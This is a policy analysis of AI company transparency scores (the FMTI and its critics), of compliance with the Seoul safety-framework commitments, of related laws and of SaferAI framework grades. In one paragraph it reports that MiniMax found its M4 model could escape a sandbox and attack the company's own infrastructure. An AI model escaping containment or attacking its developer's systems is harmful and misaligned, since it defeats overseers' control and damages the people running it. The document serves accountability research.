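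Scores differ most by type of customer. The four business-focused companies averaged 68.0, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers 30.3, and the two consumer-focused ones 22.5. According to Stanford CRFM, the business-focused companies earned around five times as many points on resources as the others. Businesses that build products on a model take on some of its risks, so they have reason to ask how the developer made it. Amazon, however, is also business-focused and scored only 39. The rule on information held by others probably also raises business-focused companies' scores, because a company whose customers run its model can often truthfully say that it lacks the data. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also wrote their own reports for the index, unlike the three companies compared here with the US labs.

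### The EleutherAI critique

The most detailed criticism of the index dates from its first edition. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They published the critique with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open models. They disclosed that they or their institutions had worked on BLOOMZ, the model the FMTI team used to score Hugging Face, so they had a stake in the result.

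Critics' main complaint was that many questions made sense only for a company running its model as an online service. EleutherAI counted more than ten that did not apply to a research model anyone could download. The makers of BLOOMZ could not know how many people their model affected, and secretly monitoring its users would have been wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 got half the points on methods and basic model information, although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model. Releasing the weights and training data, which many researchers consider the core of transparency, accounted for only three points out of 100.

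The critics also found plain mistakes. The scorers recorded that BLOOMZ's makers had not disclosed who owned the computers they used, although they had done so in the model's paper. The critics' corrected score for BLOOMZ was 85, in a year when no company officially scored more than 54. The 85 may be generous, since the critics were scoring work connected with their own institutions, but the mistake about computer ownership doesn't depend on judgement.

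The third objection was that companies would try to raise their scores without changing what they did. Companies could hire people to write a document for every indicator, but small teams could not afford to.

The FMTI team does not appear to have published a formal reply, but EleutherAI quotes messages in which the team pointed out that open developers could score on six indicators related to releasing weights. The critics answered that GPT-4, a closed model, had earned five of those six points. The team also said it would give credit to developers who stated that they did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might later accuse them of.

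In 2025 the team rewrote most of the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the other 36 were revisions of old ones. Wan and colleagues thank Lambert for reviewing the new set, so at least one of the critics had a say in it. Several of the specific complaints no longer apply:

- OpenAI got none of the four points for basic information on the model, where GPT-4 had once done well.
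- Research papers clearly count as evidence, as DeepSeek's score shows.
- Companies that rent computers can explain why they lack energy figures.
- A developer that places no restrictions on users now gets the point for saying so.

The weighting has changed much less. Open weights still earn one point, and giving outsiders access to the training data or enough detail to reassemble it can earn two more, so the total is still three. Some indicators overlap, as they did in 2023. For example, DeepSeek earned two points from a single passage about filtering its data, one for naming the methods and one for explaining their purpose.

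The evidence on whether companies game the index is mixed. Wan and colleagues observe that almost every IBM answer copies the format of their own examples, as critics predicted. But IBM also disclosed real information. It estimated that one of its Granite models cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, and it was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data. Two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, outscored Google, Amazon and Meta, contrary to the critics' fear that the largest companies would gain most from the index.

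The index now largely reflects its critics' central point. EleutherAI said that if the index was meant to evaluate service providers, it should say so, and Wan and colleagues now describe it as a way to measure the transparency of AI companies. The team still excludes universities and nonprofits rather than adapting the questions to them, but the new rules have weakened the case for excluding them. A developer can now earn the points on outside products and on its largest business users by stating that it has no access to the relevant figures. The makers of Apertus or Falcon could truthfully say this about copies of their models that other people download and run.

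## How evidence is gathered and what taking part is worth

A developer usually makes such statements only when asked. It has little reason to announce on its website that it lacks figures on how other firms use its model, but it can easily say so on a form. Seven of the thirteen companies on the 2025 FMTI filled in such a form, and they averaged 54 points. The other six, including Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, supplied no evidence, so the FMTI team relied on desk research, collecting evidence from public sources. Those six averaged 25 points.

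### Two routes to a score

The seven companies that took part had four weeks to answer all 100 indicators, and the FMTI team allowed up to two more weeks on request. According to Wan and colleagues, this gave companies time to collect information from different internal teams and decide what they could release. A company could include facts it had never published, which became public when the FMTI team released its report.

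Also in May and June 2025, the team compiled reports on the other six. It searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and filings with regulators. Some of this material was in Chinese. For example, the scorers consulted Chinese-language pages about Alibaba Cloud's services and university programmes to find out whether Alibaba gives outside researchers free credits for its models. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, they found general programmes but no credits for Qwen, so Alibaba did not get the point.

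If Alibaba had filled in the form, it could have earned that point by writing that it gives no such credits. When scoring relies on desk research, a company gets zero for anything it hasn't publicly addressed.

The team generally accepts only what a company itself has made public, so that unconfirmed press reports do not affect the score. When scoring Alibaba on licensed training data, the team noted a page on the website of CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, as evidence of a deal with China Media Group. It gave no point because Alibaba itself had not provided information about specific licensed data. This rule could disadvantage national developers, because the ministry that funds a model or the public centre that hosts its training may publish the details instead. But the team did not apply the rule strictly to Mistral, accepting government pages as evidence of its commitments.

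Scorers doing desk research can also be generous. They gave Alibaba the point for disclosing its computing provider because a help page states that Alibaba Cloud developed Qwen. The inference is reasonable, but the sentence they quote doesn't mention whose computers trained the model.

For all thirteen companies, the two scorers worked independently. They disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores and settled these by discussion.

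### The rebuttal stage

Starting in August 2025, the team sent every company its draft report and scores, whether or not the company had taken part. Companies had a week to respond, though many then exchanged long emails or held calls with the team. On average, they clarified or updated their answers on about 19 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66. A few changes came from the team applying its own criteria more consistently.

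Wan and colleagues don't state how many companies the average gain of 9.71 points covers, but it is almost certainly the seven that wrote their own reports. Scores are whole numbers, and among groups of up to thirteen companies, only a group of seven can produce that average (68 points divided by seven). Those seven companies' draft scores would have averaged about 44, so they were already well ahead of the other six before the rebuttal stage.

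Anthropic and DeepSeek also commented on their drafts, although neither had written a report. Anthropic dealt extensively with the team, so its score of 46 is not based on desk research alone. Wan and colleagues do not report how many points either company gained.

Anthropic answered that the information for 27 indicators was proprietary, which accounts for half of the 54 points it missed. These answers earn no points, but they assure readers that the scorers didn't overlook a document, an assurance that readers of Alibaba's report don't have.

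### People and an AI agent search the same companies

The team also tested how well its AI agent could do the desk research. The agent could make up to ten searches per indicator, only on the company's official sites and pages, and could read any PDFs it found there. It scored each indicator, but the team used only its evidence and explanations. Team members then compared the agent's findings with their own and marked which search had found more relevant information. The table shows the number of indicators on which each did better.

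| Company | Agent found more (all 100) | People found more (all 100) | Agent found more (36 on use) | People found more (34 on resources) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 16 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Midjourney | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral | 17 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| xAI | 13 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

For each company, the agent found information that people had missed on 8 to 17 indicators, and missed information that people had found on 4 to 16. It did best on the indicators about use, where the relevant facts are scattered across policies and help pages. People did better than the agent on the indicators about resources, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the need to read a few long technical documents closely.

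The human searchers erred mostly by missing relevant material, while the agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and it often took an expert to tell the difference. The judges belonged to the team whose searches they were comparing with the agent's, which weakens the comparison. The agent was built on an Anthropic model, which might have helped it find Anthropic's documents, but its results for that company were close to the average.

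Alibaba was the only company for which the agent did not find more than the other search. The two searches also differed most on Alibaba, finding different amounts on 32 indicators, compared with 12 to 23 for the other companies. Each search missed much of what the other found, so there is probably more evidence that neither found.

How a company publishes may matter more than language, since DeepSeek is Chinese, like Alibaba, and its results are close to Anthropic's. The scorers' sources for Alibaba include separate Chinese and international help sites, a university site, a Qwen blog, a technical report and pages on GitHub and Hugging Face. DeepSeek puts much of its technical information into a few English-language papers. Two Chinese companies are too few to separate the effect of language from that of scattered documents, and a large foreign developer may well have both problems.

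Finding more information does not always raise a company's score. The agent found extra material on 14 of the indicators about use, but Alibaba scored only 8 points in that domain, so at least six of those finds added no points. Anything both searches missed would probably have added a few points to Alibaba's total of 26, not enough to bring it near IBM's score.

For a foreign developer, a point is generally more reliable than a zero, because the scorers usually quote the text that earned the point, and anyone can check it. A zero may mean that the developer disclosed nothing, or that the scorers didn't find the right page.

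### What taking part is worth

The seven companies that wrote their own reports scored an average of 54.1, and the other six averaged 25.0. Much of this 29-point difference comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, so it should not all be credited to taking part. The other four companies that wrote reports (Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) averaged 36.5, and Anthropic scored higher than each of them without writing one.

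Earlier editions give better evidence that taking part raises scores. In 2023 the team did all the research itself, and the average score was 37. In 2024 it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write their own reports, and the average rose to 58. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The two editions covered partly different companies, but every company that appeared in both published something new the second time. A similar effect in 2025 would explain perhaps half of the 29-point gap. That estimate is rough because the team has since rewritten most of the indicators and made several stricter.

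The effect was probably strongest for resources. On 33 of the 100 indicators in 2025, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point, and 20 of those 33 concern resources. One asks how the developer organises its staff, with headcounts for each team, which few companies would publish unprompted. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer earned it. The desk-researched companies earned about a quarter as many points on resources as the others did, but more than half as many on the model and on use. (Wan and colleagues present these figures as shares of the indicators, but they match the companies' scores only as ratios between the two groups.)

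Companies that agree to take part may already be more open. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on public material the team could have found without the company's help, such as downloadable weights or a guide to responsible use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

All thirteen companies earned two of the six points, for having terms of use and a log of changes to the model, which makes that difference look small. On the other four indicators, the companies that took part averaged 2.6 points and the rest averaged 1.5, a ratio of about 1.7, compared with about 2.2 on the whole index. Much of the gap may therefore come from how open the participating companies already were, although four indicators are too few to establish this.

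The two effects are hard to separate in Mistral's scores. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and scored 55, then did not write one in 2025 and scored 18. Between the two reports, its flagship also changed from an open model to a closed one. Anthropic stopped writing its own report too, but its score fell by only 5 points, while Meta wrote a report in both years and still lost 29. Not writing a report probably accounts for some of Mistral's 37-point drop, but the published scores cannot show how much.

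The points companies gain by taking part represent real disclosure, because anyone can now read what they wrote. They also suggest that some developers will release more when asked. A ministry considering Mistral could send it the same 100 questions and might learn much more than its score of 18 suggests. The AI Safety Index also relies partly on companies' own answers, and five leading companies completed its survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

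### The US lead

The next table breaks down the US lead of 7.5 points by who wrote the report, with the number of companies in brackets.

| Headquarters | Company wrote the report | FMTI team wrote the report | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.2 (6) | 24.7 (3) | 43.0 (9) |
| Elsewhere | 66.0 (1) | 25.3 (3) | 35.5 (4) |
| All | 54.1 (7) | 25.0 (6) | 40.7 (13) |

Among the desk-researched companies, the three American ones (Anthropic with 46, xAI and Midjourney with 14 each) average about 25 points, as do the three from elsewhere (DeepSeek with 32, Alibaba with 26 and Mistral with 18). AI21 Labs, the only non-US company to write its own report, scored above the average of the American companies that did so. The US lead appears only when the two kinds of report are combined, because two thirds of the American companies wrote their own and only a quarter of the others did. If only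 a quarter of the American companies had done so, and their average score for each kind of report had stayed the same, the US average would have been about 31.5, 4 points below the others' average.

So the US lead is poor evidence that American companies publish more than foreign ones without being asked. But results from six companies can't rule out that nationality matters. The American average among them depends heavily on Anthropic and would be 14 without it. Anthropic also had the benefit of its exchanges with the team, and the six aren't a random sample of American or foreign developers.

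Taking part may be related to nationality. Wan and colleagues name 22 companies that were contacted. Six of the 13 with headquarters in the United States agreed to write a report, compared with one of the nine others. If American companies take part more often because they are more open, comparing only companies with the same kind of report would hide that difference. But American companies may just find it easier to say yes to a team that is based in their own country and that they have worked with before.

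Mistral is most fairly compared with the other companies scored through desk research. Its score of 18 is below their average of 25 but above the scores of xAI and Midjourney. OpenAI scored 35, but it wrote its own answers and defended them in the rebuttal stage, which may have raised its score. The 17-point gap between the two companies therefore probably overstates how much more OpenAI discloses unprompted.

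### How to check a developer's score

The FMTI team publishes its reports, so a reader can check any score in a few steps.

1. Find out who wrote the report. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists the seven companies that submitted their own and the six whose reports the team prepared. For those six, also check whether the company commented on the draft, as Anthropic and DeepSeek did.
2. Look up the indicator in the developer's report. The entry gives the score, the evidence, the source and the scorers' reason. Take care not to read the invented example answer as the developer's own words.
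3. If the developer earned the point, open the source and confirm that it concerns the model scored. Some entries have no usable source. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek two points for describing how it filters its data, but entered the source as "Not disclosed". In such a case, search for the quoted passage.
4. If the developer got a zero, see whether it refused to answer, gave only part of the information, or gave none that the scorers could find. Then check where they looked. For Alibaba's missing list of risks, the entry names only the technical report, Hugging Face and GitHub.
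5. Where the search looks narrow, search the developer's own sites in its main language, then ask the developer directly. Any document that turns up must date from before the team finalised its scores to count as something the scorers missed.
6. Compare the total first with those of companies whose reports came about in the same way.

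## Checking whether signatories kept the Seoul commitments

Twenty companies have now promised under the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework. The share that kept the promise ranges from 30% to 70%, depending on what a framework has to contain, even though checking for one document should be easier than checking 100 separate disclosures.

### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments, which co-hosted the summit, announced the commitments on May 21, 2024. The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs on managing risk, accountability and transparency. Each company must set thresholds at which severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces them. It must also explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy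 the model at all.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to show that they had kept them by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

The wording of the commitments leaves signatories a lot of room. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can define them by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or by the safeguards in place. The only condition is that it must be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a framework is good enough, and a company that publishes nothing faces no penalty.

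The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Very few companies have such a model at any given time, so a national developer could argue that its own models are not advanced enough to be covered. That is a reasonable excuse for not running every test on every model, but a poor one for not publishing a framework, since the company knew roughly where its models stood when it signed. Naver, G42 and Cohere were not at the frontier, and all three published frameworks. METR also offers a sample framework for "pre-frontier" developers.

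Under the commitments, a company may keep details of implementation from the public if releasing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share those details with trusted parties, including its home government. This provision matters especially for developers close to a state. TII, for example, could satisfy it by reporting to its own parent body. The exception doesn't extend to the framework itself, which every signatory promised to publish.

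### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The table lists the sixteen original signatories, followed by the four that joined later. The British government added more organisations to its page for the commitments on February 7, 2025, three days before the deadline, although the companies may have agreed earlier.

| Signatory | Headquarters | Joined | Status on METR's list, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
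| Amazon | US | May 2024 | Published |
| Anthropic | US | May 2024 | Published |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | Published |
| G42 | UAE | May 2024 | Published |
| Google | US | May 2024 | Published (by Google DeepMind) |
| IBM | US | May 2024 | Summary of existing governance only |
| Inflection AI | US | May 2024 | Not published |
| Meta | US | May 2024 | Published |
| Microsoft | US | May 2024 | Published |
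| Mistral | France | May 2024 | Not published |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Published |
| OpenAI | US | May 2024 | Published |
| Samsung | South Korea | May 2024 | Framework for on-device AI only |
| TII | UAE | May 2024 | Not published |
| xAI | US | May 2024 | Published |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) | China | May 2024 | Not published |
| 01.AI | China | Later | Not published |
| Magic | US | Later | Published |
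| MiniMax | China | Later | Not published |
| Nvidia | US | Later | Published |

By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) had published a safety framework, the same number METR had counted in March. The deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish. G42 released its framework four days before the deadline and linked it to the Seoul commitments, according to Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025). Companies that missed the deadline had little reason to hurry afterward.

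If IBM and Samsung count, the rate rises to 70%. They probably shouldn't, because neither company's document is a framework focused on severe risks.

A stricter reading could also give a figure below 60%. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, though this is not automatically a breach, because the commitments allow other kinds of threshold. The strictest test in the next table also requires a framework to set conditions for halting both deployment and development, which goes somewhat beyond the promise "not to develop or deploy". Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 pass this test.

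| What counts as keeping the promise | All signatories | US | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any related document, including IBM's and Samsung's | 14 of 20 (70%) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| A published safety framework | 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 9 of 20 (45%) | 8 of 11 (73%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| A framework with thresholds and both halting conditions | 6 of 20 (30%) | 5 of 11 (45%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

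American signatories are ahead on every test. On the FMTI, their lead depended on who wrote the reports, but here METR looked for the same thing from every company. A missing framework is also easy to notice, and a company that has published one has good reason to tell METR.

The gap does not seem to come from state involvement. Six of the nine non-US signatories have some evidence of state backing. Three of those six (G42, Naver and Cohere) had published frameworks for severe risks, and three (TII, Mistral and Z.ai) had not. None of the three signatories without such evidence (Samsung, 01.AI and MiniMax) had published one. Naver is a doubtful case because it published before its government chose it for anything, but leaving it out only changes the result to two of five. Being Chinese predicts the outcome better, since none of the three Chinese signatories had published. But three companies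 are very few, and each may have had its own reasons.

The missing frameworks from Inflection and 01.AI matter less than the others. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed, and 01.AI stopped training very large models in early 2025. Excluding these two companies, 12 of 18 signatories, or 67%, have published a framework. TII and Mistral don't have a similar reason for lacking one, because both still release new models.

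### The missing frameworks in 2026

None of the signatories that METR counted as lacking a framework appears to have published one since, although several have done things that a framework would normally describe.

TII has the best claim that its models fall outside the definition of frontier AI. In January 2026 it released Falcon H1R, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, according to Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026). In May, TII (2026) announced Falcon Perception, a 600-million-parameter model that helps machines interpret images. A model that small is unlikely to pose the kind of risk the commitments were written for. Still, TII's chief executive told Computer Weekly that Abu Dhabi pursues research that is "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". A short framework explaining why TII considers its models low-risk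 would support its claim and fulfil its commitment, and would probably take little effort to write.

Mistral had not published a framework by June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July index. Its position has since become harder to defend. On October 6, Mistral launched Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that it calls its most capable to date and the best open model for cybersecurity work. Later that month it released the weights and advertised the model as "Trusted by Defenders". Skill at finding flaws in software also helps attackers, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. A release like this is when an outsider would most want to know what tests the company ran and what result would have stopped it.

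The Future of Life Institute also recorded Z.ai's framework as unpublished in June. Two months later, Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model on safety grounds. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Paragraph III of the commitments calls for such measures. Z.ai has not published a rule for when it will hold back weights again.

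MiniMax is a similar case. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article for the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) reports that MiniMax found its new M4 model could break some published encryption schemes, escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public release and will offer them separately to a small group of Chinese research institutions. The company evidently tests for dangerous abilities and acts on the results, but it has not published thresholds against which anyone could judge its decision.

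In early December 2026, DeepSeek, which never signed the commitments, published a policy on systemic risk. According to Ma, it describes how the company will assess and reduce threats from more powerful models, and sets stricter safety requirements for releasing the most advanced ones. The Global Times has an interest in presenting Chinese firms as responsible, but the policy is publicly available on DeepSeek's website. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the commitments seems to have published such a policy.

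The best current estimate for late 2026 is still twelve of twenty. But companies can change a framework after publishing it, and a count of documents misses those changes. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approaches a red line, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Under the Seoul text, companies may change their frameworks if they publicly explain the changes. But signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds, and a pledge that depends on rivals is hard to reconcile with that promise. METR's comparison covers earlier versions of some of these policies, so the figure of 30% for the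 strictest test may now be too high.

### The Midas Project's grades

As the deadline passed, the Midas Project released the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which evaluates whether each company's framework does what the company promised. The project says the tracker measures progress on "five key components", but the project's home page does not name them. The most likely candidates are the five paragraphs of the commitments that deal with managing risk. These cover assessing risks, setting thresholds, planning safeguards, deciding what to do when a model reaches a threshold, and investing in doing all of this better.

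According to The Midas Project, ten of the sixteen original signatories did not publicly fulfil every component of the commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, gives a finer breakdown, reporting that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Anthropic received the top grade, a B-, and six organisations received an F.

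METR listed ten of the same sixteen companies as having published a framework, while the Midas Project found that six had kept the promise. Meta and xAI account for part of the difference. Both had published something by the deadline, but the Midas Project found that neither had met every component of the promise, and xAI's document was still a draft.

Some of the other policies from that period had escape clauses. Meta promised to limit access to its riskiest models and protect them from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its own safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether these companies published what they had promised, because a company arguably hasn't committed to something it can drop when it becomes expensive.

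Mistral is the only national developer that the press summary names as having failed. By METR's list, six of the original sixteen signatories lack a framework for severe risks: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, TII and Z.ai. The Midas Project also gave exactly six Fs, probably to the same companies. If so, G42 and Naver received passing grades of B- or lower. The match could be a coincidence, so a particular company's grade is best taken from the tracker itself.

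The tracker's author advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. The announcement described them as one opinionated view of the written commitments and, where there was evidence, of how companies carried them out. The warning is fair because each grade combines whether a company published a policy, how good the policy is and sometimes whether the company followed it, so a C could mean a strong policy that was ignored or a weak one that was followed.

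The author also planned to keep the tracker up to date, but no grades later than February 2025 seem to have appeared, and the project's home page still says that the deadline "has now arrived". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all replaced the policies they had in February 2025. The tracker is useful as a record of who met the deadline, but its grades are too old for comparing companies in late 2026.

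### A comparison with the White House commitments

AI companies had made similar commitments before Seoul. In July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Two of the four authors also worked on the FMTI, and the method is similar. The team split the commitments into 30 specific indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had done what the indicator described.

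OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A rubric like this has two advantages over the Midas Project's letter grades. Readers can see where a company lost points and disagree with one decision without rejecting the rest. It also covers evidence of conduct, not just policy. METR found that eleven of the twelve published safety frameworks include measures to secure model weights (Naver's is the exception), but far fewer companies had published evidence that they secure them. The two sets of companies only partly overlap, so the figures can't be compared directly, but promises are clearly much easier to find than proof that companies kept them.

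Like the other scorecards, the study can't distinguish companies that lack a practice from those that haven't published it, and companies have good reasons not to describe security measures in detail. The zeros are therefore poor evidence that eleven companies leave their weights unprotected. Wang's team concluded that, as part of any commitment, companies should disclose how they are meeting it in a form that others can verify.

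The study is more useful as a model for assessing national developers than as a source of scores for them. Ten of its sixteen companies also signed at Seoul, but Cohere is the only one of them with evidence of state backing. Nobody seems to have built a 30-indicator rubric for the Seoul commitments, but one could be written from the existing text, which also asks companies to reward outsiders for finding flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publicly report what their models can and cannot do. Scorers could then check TII and Mistral on much more than one missing document.

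### Where the law now requires a framework

Since the Seoul summit, lawmakers in several places have turned parts of the voluntary commitments into legal duties. Stelling and colleagues cite this as one reason the frameworks are becoming more important. The laws differ in who must write a framework and who can read it.

| Law | Who has a duty to manage severe risks | Who receives the document | National developers it probably reaches |
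|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | The EU's AI Office; the public sees a summary at most | Mistral, if its largest model is over the line |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The public | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations | The science ministry | None so far |

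The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks from them, and that the voluntary Code of Practice gives guidance on how to comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security duties. A developer that follows the code writes a framework and, for each model, a report much like a system card. The code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, lists four risks that every developer must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

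Both documents go to the AI Office. The code asks developers to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company can comply without publishing a framework. Mistral has signed the code, according to the Future of Life Institute, and may well have a framework that only the AI Office has read. That would be a good sign about its practices but would not fulfil the promise it made at Seoul.

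Whether Mistral needs one depends on how much computing power it used. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter for each token of training data:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Large 4 uses 49 billion of its parameters at a time, so training it on about 34 trillion tokens would take it past 10^25 operations. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, but Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3, so Large 4 could be above or below that threshold. This is one practical reason a regulator might care about the FMTI's questions on data size and computing power, on which Mistral scored no points.

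Other public developers fall below the threshold under the same formula. Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train, and TII's Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, so TII and G42 would have the same duties as Mistral if they offered a large enough model there. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers may comply by means other than following the code. Meta has declined to sign it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

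Senate Bill 53 comes closest to making the Seoul promise law, because it requires a developer to publish its framework on its website and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and checks whether a model has reached them. The law has applied since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But its computing threshold is ten times the EU's, and Large 4 would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach it. In practice the law covers the leading US labs, most of which had already published frameworks voluntarily, but not the companies missing from METR's list.

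South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on January 22, 2026. Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The act does not require them to publish a framework. The models in the national programme are also well below the act's threshold for the largest systems. SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, uses 33 billion parameters at a time, so it would have needed about 500 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. If one of the teams does reach it, the team will report to the ministry that chose it for the programme, and outside scorers may still have no published documents to assess.

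These laws are therefore unlikely to fill the gaps in METR's list. A ministry that wants to see a national developer's framework will probably have to ask for it in the contract.

### Pledges from later summits

At the Paris summit in February 2025, companies made no promise comparable to the Seoul commitment that fell due that week. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, American and Indian companies made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated findings about how people use AI and to improve model testing in more languages and cultural settings. Several of the Indian signatories build models with government support, so these pledges cover national developers that never signed at Seoul.

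No tracker for the New Delhi pledges seems to exist. The Future of Life Institute's index has a group of indicators for voluntary commitments, but it includes nothing from either later summit. The pledges would also be harder to check than the Seoul promise, because "improve" sets no clear threshold and none requires a specific document by a specific date.

The institute does track reporting under the G7's Hiroshima process, which needs much less outside checking. Developers answer a standard questionnaire on risk assessment, security, incidents and other topics, and the OECD publishes every answer in full, so anyone can see who has taken part and compare the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have submitted reports, but Meta, xAI and Mistral have not. The institute notes that the three Chinese companies in its index are based outside the G7.

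## Grading the safety frameworks that were published

G42 and Naver are both on METR's list because each has published a safety framework, but SaferAI rates G42 at 24% and Naver at 10%. How much to trust those scores depends on how SaferAI converts a framework's wording into a percentage.

### From wording to percentage

Stelling and colleagues group their 65 criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company lists known risks, looks for new ones and works out how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model is too dangerous or a safeguard too weak. Risk treatment covers security, protection against misuse, control of models that might act against their developers' wishes, and monitoring. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions,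 who checks them, and what the company tells outsiders.

Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company defines its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, for every type of risk, and a description in words is enough. Meta scored 75% because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from scams. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term. A separate criterion is whether the company expresses its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and no company scored above 10% on it.

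SaferAI scores each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 10% for barely acknowledging the subject and 50% for a reasonable treatment with important gaps. It earns less for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". For some criteria, a company can earn the same score in different ways, for example by having outsiders run a test instead of running it itself. SaferAI then weights the criteria by how important it thinks each one is.

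One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed every score for consistency, and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure inter-rater agreement, the share of items on which two independent scorers give the same score, so it is unknown how often a second SaferAI researcher would have given G42 the same marks. The FMTI's scorers worked separately and agreed on 89% of their scores.

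### How G42, Naver and OpenAI scored on security

One criterion covers how secure a model must be at each level of capability. G42 scored 90%, the highest of the twelve. It writes that an attacker, including a state or a criminal group, should be "highly unlikely" to obtain the model's weights. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75%. OpenAI came last with 10%, because it doesn't state how much security would be enough.

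Naver's first framework (2024) does not mention protecting model weights from theft. Naver scored 0% on a related criterion, which covers the security measures a company takes. OpenAI scored 40% because it describes many of its measures in detail, although it sets no clear goal for them. Amazon scored highest, at 74%, for nearly three pages on its security, including the encryption standards it uses.

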